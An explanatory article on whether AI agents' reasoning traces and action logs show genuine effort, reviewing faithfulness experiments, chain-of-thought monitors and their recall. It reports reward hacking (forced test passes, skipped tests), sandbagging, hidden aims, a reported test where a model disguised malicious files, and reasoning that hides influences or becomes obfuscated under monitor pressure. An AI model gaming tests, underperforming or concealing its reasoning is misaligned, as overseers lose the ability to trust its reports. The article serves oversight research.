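# Reading an AI agent's reasoning and action logs as evidence of genuine effort

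## What a reasoning trace is, and what it could show about effort

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It can search the web, edit files, run code or send messages, often for many steps with nobody watching each one. A run leaves a record of the reasoning the model wrote before it acted and a log of what it then did. Developers and safety researchers read both to find out whether an agent did the work its output suggests, and they increasingly use a second AI model to read them. They disagree about how well these records can answer that question, because written reasoning only partly shows the computation behind an agent's behaviour.

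### How an agent produces the record

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Text that comes before the answer can therefore serve as working memory. Users of earlier models got such text by adding "think step by step" to a prompt. Reasoning models learn to write it in training, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes. The model first writes a chain of thought, the text it produces for itself before it answers or acts. It then writes an answer, which the developer scores, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Over many rounds, this process, called reinforcement learning, works as a search for the chains of thought that most help the model reach a good score. In OpenAI's account, the developer doesn't penalize anything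 in the chain of thought itself, so training gives the model no incentive to make its reasoning look respectable. Much of the case for reading the chain of thought depends on developers continuing not to penalize it.

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes some reasoning, and then writes a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format, such as a command to run a set of tests. A surrounding program carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model delivers a final output or runs out of time. The reasoning trace is the saved chain of thought from one run. The action log holds the tool calls, their results and the agent's outputs. If the task is to fix a bug, the log shows each file the agent opened, each edit and each test result. The trace contains the reasoning between those steps,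 such as the model's comparison of possible explanations for the bug.

A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and an agent that fills the window summarises its earlier work to make room, so the record of a long task is scattered over several windows. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 checks the company's internal coding agents whenever they write such a summary, and an investigating agent can reconstruct the order of events from the transcripts of separate windows. Few organisations can afford to keep complete records. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients and pull their credit histories. They argue that storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become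 impractically expensive, and that the data sits with several companies that do not share it.

People outside the company that built the model often see only a summary of the reasoning, or none. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, divide what an observer can access into four tiers: the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each token), the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown in the user interface. Each step away from the model can lose information. A summary may drop the hedges, backtracking and self-corrections that help a reader judge how firm a conclusion was, and it may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues argue this without measuring it, because their experiments cover only activations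 and raw traces.

Restricted access limits research as well. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other developers in December 2025, it used three that give access to the full chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Business customers have a similar problem. A security executive points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that if a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor keeps the record of the run. The customer has only the logs from whichever of its own systems the agent touched.

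### Why the output is not enough

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a common situation in which an agent has changed some code, the tests pass, and a reviewer is looking over a compact list of edits. The run appears successful, but the reviewer may have no way to tell whether the tests covered the behaviour that mattered. In one set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak reports, across four models and 50 tasks, one model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

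That case at least had a check. A literature review or a security audit may have nothing comparable, and repeating the work to verify it would defeat the purpose of delegating it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that tests new models, gave a similar warning, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), that successful cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify. AISI's examples include AI safety research. Agents also do more than they used to. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, "action" tools, which directly edit files, run code or execute payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

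The reader of these records is usually a monitor, meaning a person or, more often, another language model that goes through a run and flags suspected misbehaviour. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, governments and independent organisations already use AI monitors during training, testing and deployment. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a monitor may review the agent's actions, its chain of thought (CoT), or both. A CoT-only monitor sees the task input and the reasoning, an action-only monitor sees the task input, actions and outputs, and a full-context monitor sees all of these.

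An agent's reasoning may state the purpose of its actions. An edit to a test file could be a repair or a cheat, and a sentence written just before the edit may make clear which. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several laboratories, recommends reading the reasoning for intent to misbehave, but concedes that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. OpenAI found that in almost every setting it studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs.

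### Shortcuts, sandbagging and hidden aims

The most common thing to look for is a shortcut. AISI's cybersecurity tests ask a model to find a secret string inside a simulated computer network, by a set route and under clear rules. Some models instead searched the internet for the answer or probed the evaluation software for information. AISI counts a step as cheating if it goes outside the bounds of the task or breaks a stated rule, and reaches the goal by a route the task was not meant to allow. It does not use the label to imply an intent to deceive. Most of the shortcuts in the research literature are reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The action log is often enough to expose a shortcut, because it records the web search or the altered test.

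Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to see. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can find flaws in software, and a high score would delay the model's release. A sandbagging model would miss flaws that it readily finds in other settings. Its action log could look the same as that of a weaker model trying its best, so a reader needs either a passage in the trace that suggests the model is holding back or evidence of what it can do elsewhere.

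An agent with a hidden aim may still do its assigned task well. For example, an agent told to move a company's files to a new server might move them correctly but also create an extra administrator account and leave it out of its final report. Real cases are less clear. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes an AISI test in which Anthropic's model Mythos reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and then rewrote files so that they appeared harmless, all without specific instructions to do so. It is unclear from the news report whether this concealment served an aim of the model's own or was only a means of completing the assigned task.

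All of this differs from honest failure, in which an agent attempts the task as set, keeps to the rules and gets it wrong. An agent might misread an error message, repair the wrong function, run the wrong tests and announce that everything passes. The announcement is false, but the agent took no shortcut. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists plain mistakes separately from unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, though it recommends monitoring for all of them. The result alone does not show which of these occurred. The 44% in Jarmak's figures would be the same whether every unsolved submission was an honest failure or many were something worse.

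### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the causes of the model's answer or action. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property such as cheating from the record it sees. OpenAI stresses that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, because a more capable monitor can predict more accurately from the same text, and some agents write text that is harder to read.

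A trace can omit a great deal and still reveal cheating. An invented example is a trace that reads, in full, "The date tests still fail. I'll make the function return the expected values directly." This is a very poor account of the model's computation, since it omits how the model found the function and which repairs it considered and dropped, yet any monitor would catch the shortcut. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that full faithfulness in every situation is a very high bar, and that most safety analysis may not need it. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model plan and remember, and asking whether it contains enough for developers to monitor the model in practice. METR's experiments suggested that it might, and the case is stronger for tasks too hard for a model to do without notes.

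The opposite mismatch also occurs, when the relevant material is in the trace but the monitor misjudges it. Li and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model 200 tasks that involved deciding whether a piece of code had a security flaw, then looked for signs that the written reasoning was connected to the answers. When they suppressed a direction in the model's activations associated with identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen directions. This is modest evidence of a causal link, since the difference is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and the paper does not claim to have validated the traces as faithful.

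Next, a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. All three jurors matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas marking every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Across the three models in the study, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It passed one that relied on a claim about how programs measure text length, which human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. Two human experts with the same materials agreed moderately well, so the information was usable. Judging technical correctness is a different task from spotting a confession of cheating, but a monitor of long technical runs will often have to do both.

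In the same paper's second study, a hint citing an authority sometimes changed a model's answers to factual questions. A monitor correctly separated the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have contributed nothing. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the trace's faithfulness remained unverified.

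*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studies school mathematics, where a program can check each step. It reports that correct answers often come with invalid traces, more often on harder problems, even though nothing in the set-up pushed the models to hide anything. A monitor may see a wrong derivation even when the model needed its written working to reach the answer.

### What a clean trace is worth

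Two rates describe a monitor's performance. Recall is the share of bad runs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good runs it flags. OpenAI's evaluations instead summarize performance as a single score. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 100 runs out of 1,000 contain a shortcut, and that a monitor reading the records has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the 100 runs with a shortcut and 45 of the 900 without one, so about 67% of flagged runs (90 of 135) contain a shortcut. It passes the other 865 runs as clean, and 10 of them, or about 1.2%, contain a shortcut, compared with 10% of all runs. If recall were lower and everything else stayed the same, that 1.2% would be higher.

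| Recall | Runs flagged | Shortcuts among flagged runs | Runs passed as clean | Shortcuts among clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 135 | 67% | 865 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95 | 53% | 905 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 55 | 18% | 945 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 10% | 950 | 10% |

At 10% recall, a run the monitor doesn't flag still contains a shortcut about 9.5% of the time, barely below the rate before monitoring. If recall drops to the false-positive rate, the monitor flags good and bad runs equally often, so its verdict carries no information. If *b* is the share of runs that are bad (contain a shortcut), *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the chance that an unflagged run is bad is *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]. The strength of a clean trace as evidence therefore depends on the monitor's recall, which can't be determined from the trace itself.

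The invented 10% is close to the rates AISI found. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models over 475 runs each, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If those rates replace the 10%, a clean run would contain a hidden shortcut between 0.9% and 1.7% of the time at 90% recall, and between 7% and 13% of the time at 10% recall. Over that range, the monitor's recall matters far more than which model ran the task. AISI's rates are lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases, so low recall also makes shortcuts look rarer than they are.

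A monitor's recall also depends on the model it monitors. Recall will be low wherever the model can take the shortcut without writing about it, which depends on its no-CoT ability (what it can do without written reasoning). Help Net Security reports that in AISI's tests, some models wrote barely any reasoning at the steps the monitor flagged. Recall also falls if a model can follow instructions to change what its chain of thought says or leaves out (CoT controllability), or if training produces obfuscation, where the reasoning looks harmless but the misbehaviour continues. Researchers can measure recall only on runs where they already know whether the model misbehaved, and these are mostly tests. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the reasons its results may not carry over to misbehaviour in ordinary use.

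## From 2023: does the written reasoning match what drives the answer?

To show that a trace leaves out the cause of an answer, a researcher needs another way to know the cause. Two groups found ways around this problem in 2023. One planted a cause in the prompt and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it, and the other altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Both used exam-style questions and chat models that wrote a few sentences of reasoning when asked, so their figures don't carry over to today's agents. But most later tests of faithfulness, and many of the arguments about what such tests prove, come from their methods.

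### Planting a cause in the prompt

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added something to multiple-choice prompts that pointed to one option but had no bearing on whether it was right. The addition might be a set of worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position, or a remark in which the user suggested an answer. They compared the model's answers with and without the addition, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the answers in these tests followed the bias, while the reasoning gave a different explanation and never mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues also found that models justified answers biased against certain demographic groups, again without mentioning the bias.

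*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) adapted the test for a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. When the model saw no worked examples and wrote no reasoning, a biased prompt cut its accuracy by 34.1 points. Good worked examples reduced the loss to 10.5 points. When the model was also asked to write out its reasoning, the loss was about the same, at 11.3 points.

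Deferring to a user's suggestion can be sensible, which might excuse a model for doing it. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) includes a bias without that excuse. A black square appears beside the correct answer in each worked example, and then beside a wrong option in the final question, where it gives the model no defensible reason to choose that option.

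### Tampering with the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, Claude's developer, wanted to know whether a model uses its reasoning at all. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) questions from eight multiple-choice test sets and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

They first cut each chain short, before the first sentence and then after each one, and had the model answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all four, the last three probably didn't decide it. Such reasoning is "post-hoc", meaning the model writes it after its answer is fixed.

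They also had a second model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%, so it plainly relied on its written reasoning for that problem.

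The scores below cover five of the eight test sets. A higher score means the tampering changed the answer more often, and 0 means it never did.

| Test set | Score when reasoning is cut short | Score when a mistake is inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
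| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How often the reasoning changed answers didn't correspond very well to how much it improved accuracy. On the logic questions, it often changed answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

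Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether the reasoning helped for some reason other than its meaning. If a model benefits only from the extra processing time that more tokens allow, a row of dots should help as much as sentences do. They replaced the reasoning with dots and found no gain in accuracy. If the model hides information in its choice of words, rewording should remove the benefit. They had another model paraphrase the opening of each chain without seeing the question, and accuracy barely changed. The benefit for the tested model therefore seemed to come from what the sentences meant.

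Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight test sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. To check whether difficulty explained this, Lanham and colleagues gave models addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Reliance on the written reasoning rose with the number of terms and fell with the size of the model, which suggests that models rely less on written steps when they can solve the problem without them.

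That result supports an objection from the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. If someone asked you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then took control of your voice and made you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, you might still answer "French" if you regained control before the last word. The inserted-mistake test would mark you as unfaithful because your correct answer contradicts the argument you were made to give. On easy questions, the test can therefore penalize a correct answer for being inconsistent with someone else's error.

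The essay adds that these tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text describes the model's thinking. If a model can produce an answer immediately, its written explanation might be accurate but play no part in producing that answer. An answer might also depend on information encoded in the text in a way that no human reader would notice.

The inserted-mistake test is also ambiguous because the model goes on writing after the error. It may correct the error openly, and the unchanged answer then counts as evidence that it ignored its reasoning. The test that cuts the text short avoids this problem. The two tests ranked the eight test sets in almost the same order, so open corrections probably don't account for the broad pattern. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge the deeper limit that they had no independent view of the model's internal process to compare with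 the text.

Researchers still use the method. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes corrupting steps at different positions in a chain and removing everything after them, while also examining the model's internal states, to find where the text has the most influence.

Researchers can also change how much a model depends on its written reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model split each question into simpler ones, answer those in separate contexts that didn't include the original question, and then combine the results. Its sensitivity to inserted mistakes rose from 9.6 to 33.6 on their scale, and the accuracy lost to biased prompts shrank from 11.3 points to 3.6. However, ordinary accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%. Isolating the steps kept the bias out of most of the reasoning, because the contexts for the sub-questions didn't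 contain it.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models disclose what drives their answers. They gave each model a multiple-choice question, then a second prompt with the same question and a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

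The written reasoning mostly didn't match what drove the answer. According to the commentary *ai cot reasoning is often unfaithful*, the models left out the hint in most cases, and almost always under some conditions. When Claude had to infer the answer from code, it never mentioned doing so. When the hint was a visual pattern, Claude sometimes admitted using it, but DeepSeek's R1 almost never did. The reasoning in such cases may look normal. *Unreliable narrators*, an explainer from the research institute Amii, compares reasoning traces to what a tutor might say when helping a student through a problem.

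Anthropic had published a similar test in the system card (the document of test results that accompanies a model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As METR reports it, the model acknowledged the hint in 60% of cases when it was an expert's opinion, and in none when it was code that appeared to grade the answer. METR then found that these rates were sensitive to small changes in how the prompt presented the hints. The gap between 60% and 0% may therefore reflect the prompt's wording as much as the kind of behaviour being tested.

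METR also found that guessing could inflate the results. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt, and 16 of those right on the second. In a hint experiment, those 16 could look like cases where the model had used a hint without saying so. Anthropic's later work corrects for random guessing among all the options, but a model that has ruled out one or two of them will guess right more often than the correction accounts for.

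Reasoning models may still be more open than ordinary ones. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* scored both kinds on several hints. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% and the ordinary Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. In 67% to 76% of the runs, a misleading hint failed to change a correct answer. Earlier studies automatically counted such runs as faithful, but many models didn't mention the hint in these runs either. An unmentioned hint is therefore weak evidence of concealment, since models also leave out hints that had no visible effect.

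In a separate experiment that is closer to reward hacking, Chen and colleagues trained models in environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to exploit this and seldom mentioned it in their reasoning. They had practised the exploit over many rounds of training, unlike a model that meets a hint in a single prompt. According to the commentary, this probably isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, and "rationalizing", "cheating" or "falsification" would be better names, but the result is still highly informative.

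Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's behaviour, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did so, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that leaving out a hint is not enough to make reasoning unfaithful. A model's internal computation may not reduce to a step-by-step account, so any written version will leave things out.

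The reply is a fair defence of the model, but it is less useful for monitoring. Even if the model left out the hint innocently, a monitor still needs to know whether the hint produced the answer. Whether the trace shows this in some other way depends on how much work the model must do to use the hint.

### When the model has to write it down

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) centres on the distinction between rationalisation, where the text justifies an answer the model could have reached without it, and computation, where the text holds intermediate results that the model needs for the next step. The usual tests with hints cover only rationalisation, since a model can read "the answer is A" and choose A without any working.

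Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, report that when Emmons and colleagues made the planted influence require several steps of arithmetic to use, it no longer shaped answers without appearing in the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues also asked models to evade a monitor, and the models succeeded only with detailed help or repeated attempts.

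The reason is the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. To produce a token, a transformer passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to the positions of later tokens, but it can't go directly from a late layer back to an early one. It can return only through the text, when the model writes a token that enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* concludes that any sufficiently long chain of steps, each depending on the last, must pass through the chain of thought at some point.

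As a simplified example, suppose a model has *L* layers, each layer can do one step, and a calculation needs *N* steps in sequence. The model then needs at least *N*/*L* passes, rounded up, and must write a token between passes. With 100 layers and 350 steps (both invented), it needs at least four passes and three tokens.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, so a model can pass only a little information through each token it writes. This limit doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases that part of its argument on training, because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and by default use words in roughly the way people do. The paper combines the two points into what it calls the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its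 chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but further training could make the chain of thought harder to understand.

The argument also fits the finding about dots. A row of identical dots gives a model more room for parallel calculations, but can't carry a result from one step to the next.

In August 2025 METR tested how far this resolves the issue with the hint experiments. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems that had whole-number answers, which a model could almost never guess. For each model it kept only problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right with a clue in the prompt, it had almost certainly used the clue.

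METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy one gave the answer outright. A harder one hid the answer in an email exchange about a brainteaser, where the reader had to solve the puzzle and then add 4. To measure how much a clue required written reasoning, METR showed it to the model without the original problem, demanded an immediate answer, and recorded how often the model got it right. METR called a clue trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and judged that the model needed written reasoning to use the clue if it was right at most 1% of the time. The three clues METR had copied from Anthropic's original test were trivial for every model it tried.

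METR then applied two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, and models often failed it, even with difficult clues. The relaxed standard also accepted reasoning that contained every major step of working the clue out, even if it included a false story. For example, a model that claimed to have dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, and then added 7, would fail the strict standard but pass the relaxed one, because a reader could follow the steps from the clue to the answer.

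Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. It couldn't rule out that the model had solved the problem without the clue in those three runs.

The more useful result for monitoring came from using OpenAI's o3 model as a detector. It was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had to judge whether the solution was genuine. Its recall was 99.3% and its false-positive rate 3.8%. Recall averaged 99% even on trivial clues, which the reasoning often failed to mention. Even when a trace leaves out the clue, an answer to a very hard problem is suspicious if it comes without enough working. METR also had people try to obscure the models' reasoning with prompts, but they did not defeat the detector.

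These numbers are strong, but the set-up was rather artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues by default, so METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed models to use them, which may also have encouraged models to mention them. The runs with clues also involved problems the model couldn't solve, while the runs without clues involved problems it sometimes could, so a detector might pick up that difference instead of the use of a clue. METR noted that Emmons and colleagues had studied reasoning written as ordinary output, which training already pushes to be informative. The two studies therefore support the same conclusion about different kinds of text.

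The necessity argument applies only to tasks that are hard for the model. On simpler tasks, a model may still write down its thoughts out of what *Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls a propensity to think out loud, but nothing in the architecture requires it to. Later measurements track how much models can do without writing, and as that grows, the argument will apply to fewer tasks. Even on hard tasks, it guarantees only that some of the reasoning will appear. The paper allows that a trace might contain the harmless part while the incriminating part stays inside the model.

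Much misbehaviour takes little reasoning. METR expects that monitors reading the chain of thought may miss a model taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé, telling users what they want to hear, or acting slightly differently during a test. It hopes that the worst actions, such as planning sabotage or inserting a hidden flaw into a program, are complicated enough that a model has to write out its reasoning. Overseers can also make misbehaviour require more reasoning. A model might tell a lie without any written reasoning, but if overseers question two copies of it separately, both copies have to settle on the same lie.

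### Causes that never have to be written down

In a study published in August 2026, Duzan and Cooper Stickland measure how well monitors detect such simple influences. They compare two ways of delivering the same irrelevant detail in the same task. In the implicit version, the user mentions the detail in passing. For example, a user who wants help choosing between two airlines remarks that people have criticised one of them for its labour practices. In the explicit version, the user tells the model to act on the detail and to keep it out of the reasoning. For seven reasoning models, they count the cases in which the detail changed the model's behaviour, then give the reasoning to a monitor and ask whether the detail played a part.

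The benchmark has four kinds of task. In the first, models choose between two everyday products or services. In the second, they rate poems, essays, job candidates or the urgency of medical cases. In the third, they answer very hard exam questions after seeing worked examples whose correct answers are all in the same position, much as in the 2023 experiments. In the fourth, they write a program and choose which software library to use. The table shows the share of changed decisions that the monitor traced to the detail.

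| Task | Detail mentioned in passing | Model told to act on the detail and conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 16% | 62% |
| Ratings | 57% | 68% |
| Hard exam questions | 19% | 60% |
| Choice of software library | 93% | 94% |

The monitor did better when the model was trying to hide something. An instruction to conceal gives the model something to think about, and models tend to repeat it in their reasoning. A passing remark can change a decision without leaving such a trace. A hard task makes a model write about the task, but not necessarily about whatever else is influencing its answer. The exam questions show this most clearly. The models needed written reasoning to do well on them and wrote at length about the content of each option, but copying a position from the examples took no extra working.

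Recall alone exaggerates the contrast, however, because it ignores false alarms. In everyday choices where the user gave an explicit instruction and the model's choice didn't change, the monitor still identified the instruction as the cause 39% of the time, because the reasoning discussed it. For passing remarks, the rate was only 3%. On a combined score that also counts false alarms, the two versions were nearly equal for the ratings task (0.49 and 0.50), but the gap remained large for everyday choices and exam questions.

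The low recall is the main problem for a reader faced with a clean trace. If the monitor had the 16% recall and 3% false-positive rate of the everyday choices, and one decision in ten were affected, a clean verdict would lower the chance of a hidden influence only from 10% to just under 9%, even though the monitor was told exactly which detail to look for. Using more monitors didn't help much. When a case counted as caught if any of five different monitors flagged it, they found 27% of the affected everyday choices and 21% of the affected exam answers.

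Developers can make this worse without intending to. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland added an instruction to focus on practical factors, as a company might do to reduce bias, recall on everyday choices fell to 5%. The models usually left the detail out of their stated reasons, but it kept changing their decisions at nearly the same rate. A similar instruction lowered recall in the library task from 93% to 57%.

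The study also tests the necessity argument directly. It replaced a plain remark about an airline in the prompt with scattered facts about who owned whom, which the model had to link together to connect the airline to the misconduct. Most models struggled to do this without writing once the chain had six links. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could manage six, so their chains had fifteen. On everyday choices, the monitor's recall rose from 12% to 51%, and for Opus alone it rose from 6% to 76%. The increase is in the same direction as the results from Emmons and colleagues and from METR, but the monitor still missed about half of the changed decisions. A model can work out a connection in writing without giving it as the reason for its choice.

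These results have limits. For the Claude models, the monitor saw only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the detail. The behaviour was also mild, since preferring one airline because of its rival's labour record is hardly misconduct. The study doesn't establish why the library task was so much easier to monitor than the everyday choices, so nobody can yet predict from the type of task how much a model's reasoning will reveal about what drives its answer.

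Even so, an agent that cuts corners out of habit is more like the case of the passing remark than the instruction to conceal. If training has often rewarded a shortcut, the model can take it without deliberating, and the prompt contains no instruction about it that the model might repeat in its reasoning. Suppose an agent has learned to run a quick subset of tests instead of the full set. Choosing the shorter command takes almost no reasoning, and the trace may contain an ordinary technical reason for it or none. A clean trace is then weak evidence that the agent did the full work, and the action log is better evidence because it records which tests the agent ran. A shortcut that takes planning, such as working out what a hidden grading program checks and writing code to satisfy it, is more likely to show up in the reasoning.

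The exploit that Chen and colleagues trained into their models is closer to a habit than a prompt's influence is, and the models rarely mentioned it. This extends the findings beyond Duzan and Cooper Stickland's measurements, which covered influences from the prompt. Duzan and Cooper Stickland also ran a small test on models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the monitor's recall on the library task fell from 75% before that training to 25% after 1,200 steps, though these figures rest on few cases. In the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, recall was 88% before the training and between 92% and 94% afterwards.

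## From March 2025: monitors that read reasoning, and the effect of training against them

The models that Chen, Benton and colleagues trained to exploit hints seldom wrote about doing so. By contrast, OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a coding agent it was training cheated on its tasks and often announced it beforehand in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack" (*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, 2025). In the full study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested whether another model could catch the agent by reading what it wrote. They then trained a different agent with such a monitor's verdict as part of its reward. That agent cheated less, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating that remained.

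### A weaker model as the monitor

The agent in the first experiment was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, ahead of o1 and o3-mini on hard reasoning. In each task, it had to add a feature to a code repository so that all the unit tests passed. A unit test is a short program that checks whether one piece of code behaves as it should. The reward depended on the tests, so any trick that made them pass got the same reward as a working feature.

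Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o as the monitor, an older model that is much weaker at programming than the agent. They gave it no special training and prompted it to look for signs that the agent had hacked or skipped the tests. One version received only the agent's tool calls and outputs, while the other also received its reasoning. The paper calls the second version a "CoT monitor", but it was a full-context monitor because it received the actions too.

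During training the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One exploited a bug that let it end the program before all the tests had run. The other triggered a signal that makes the testing software skip a test. Both left distinctive text in the code, so the researchers could find instances with a simple search and check how many each monitor had caught.

| Monitor | Recall on early exits | Recall on skipped tests | Recall on both | Flagged runs that the text search confirmed |
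|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | 40% | 80% | 60% | about 81% |
| Full-context | 93% | 97% | 95% | about 77% |

The figures in the last column suggest that the full-context monitor did not achieve its higher recall by flagging runs indiscriminately. These figures understate the accuracy of both monitors, because the monitors were checking for any kind of misbehaviour and the text search detected only two kinds.

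Baker and colleagues ran the monitor during training and patched the bugs behind each hack once they noticed it. They claim only modest help from the monitor with these two hacks, which appeared in almost every run and so were hard to overlook. Researchers noticed the early exits at the same time as the monitor flagged them. The monitor flagged the skipped tests first, but Baker and colleagues think people would soon have spotted those too.

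The monitor was probably more useful for hacks that worked only on particular problems. Where the tests checked little, the agent wrote placeholder functions. It recovered reference solutions that someone had failed to remove, and it replaced software libraries with its own versions to get around their checks. In one run it reasoned that a genuine solution would be hard, noticed that the tests checked only one function, and made a verification step always return "true". GPT-4o flagged all of these, but nobody had an independent list of such hacks, so the paper gives no recall for them, and the 95% applies only to two simple and very common hacks. The researchers had found few problem-specific hacks that the monitor missed, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

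GPT-4o mini, an even smaller model, also caught a fair number of hacks. This matters because developers want to use older, trusted models to check newer, untrusted ones. Recognising a written plan to skip the tests takes much less skill than finding a planted flaw in thousands of lines of code.

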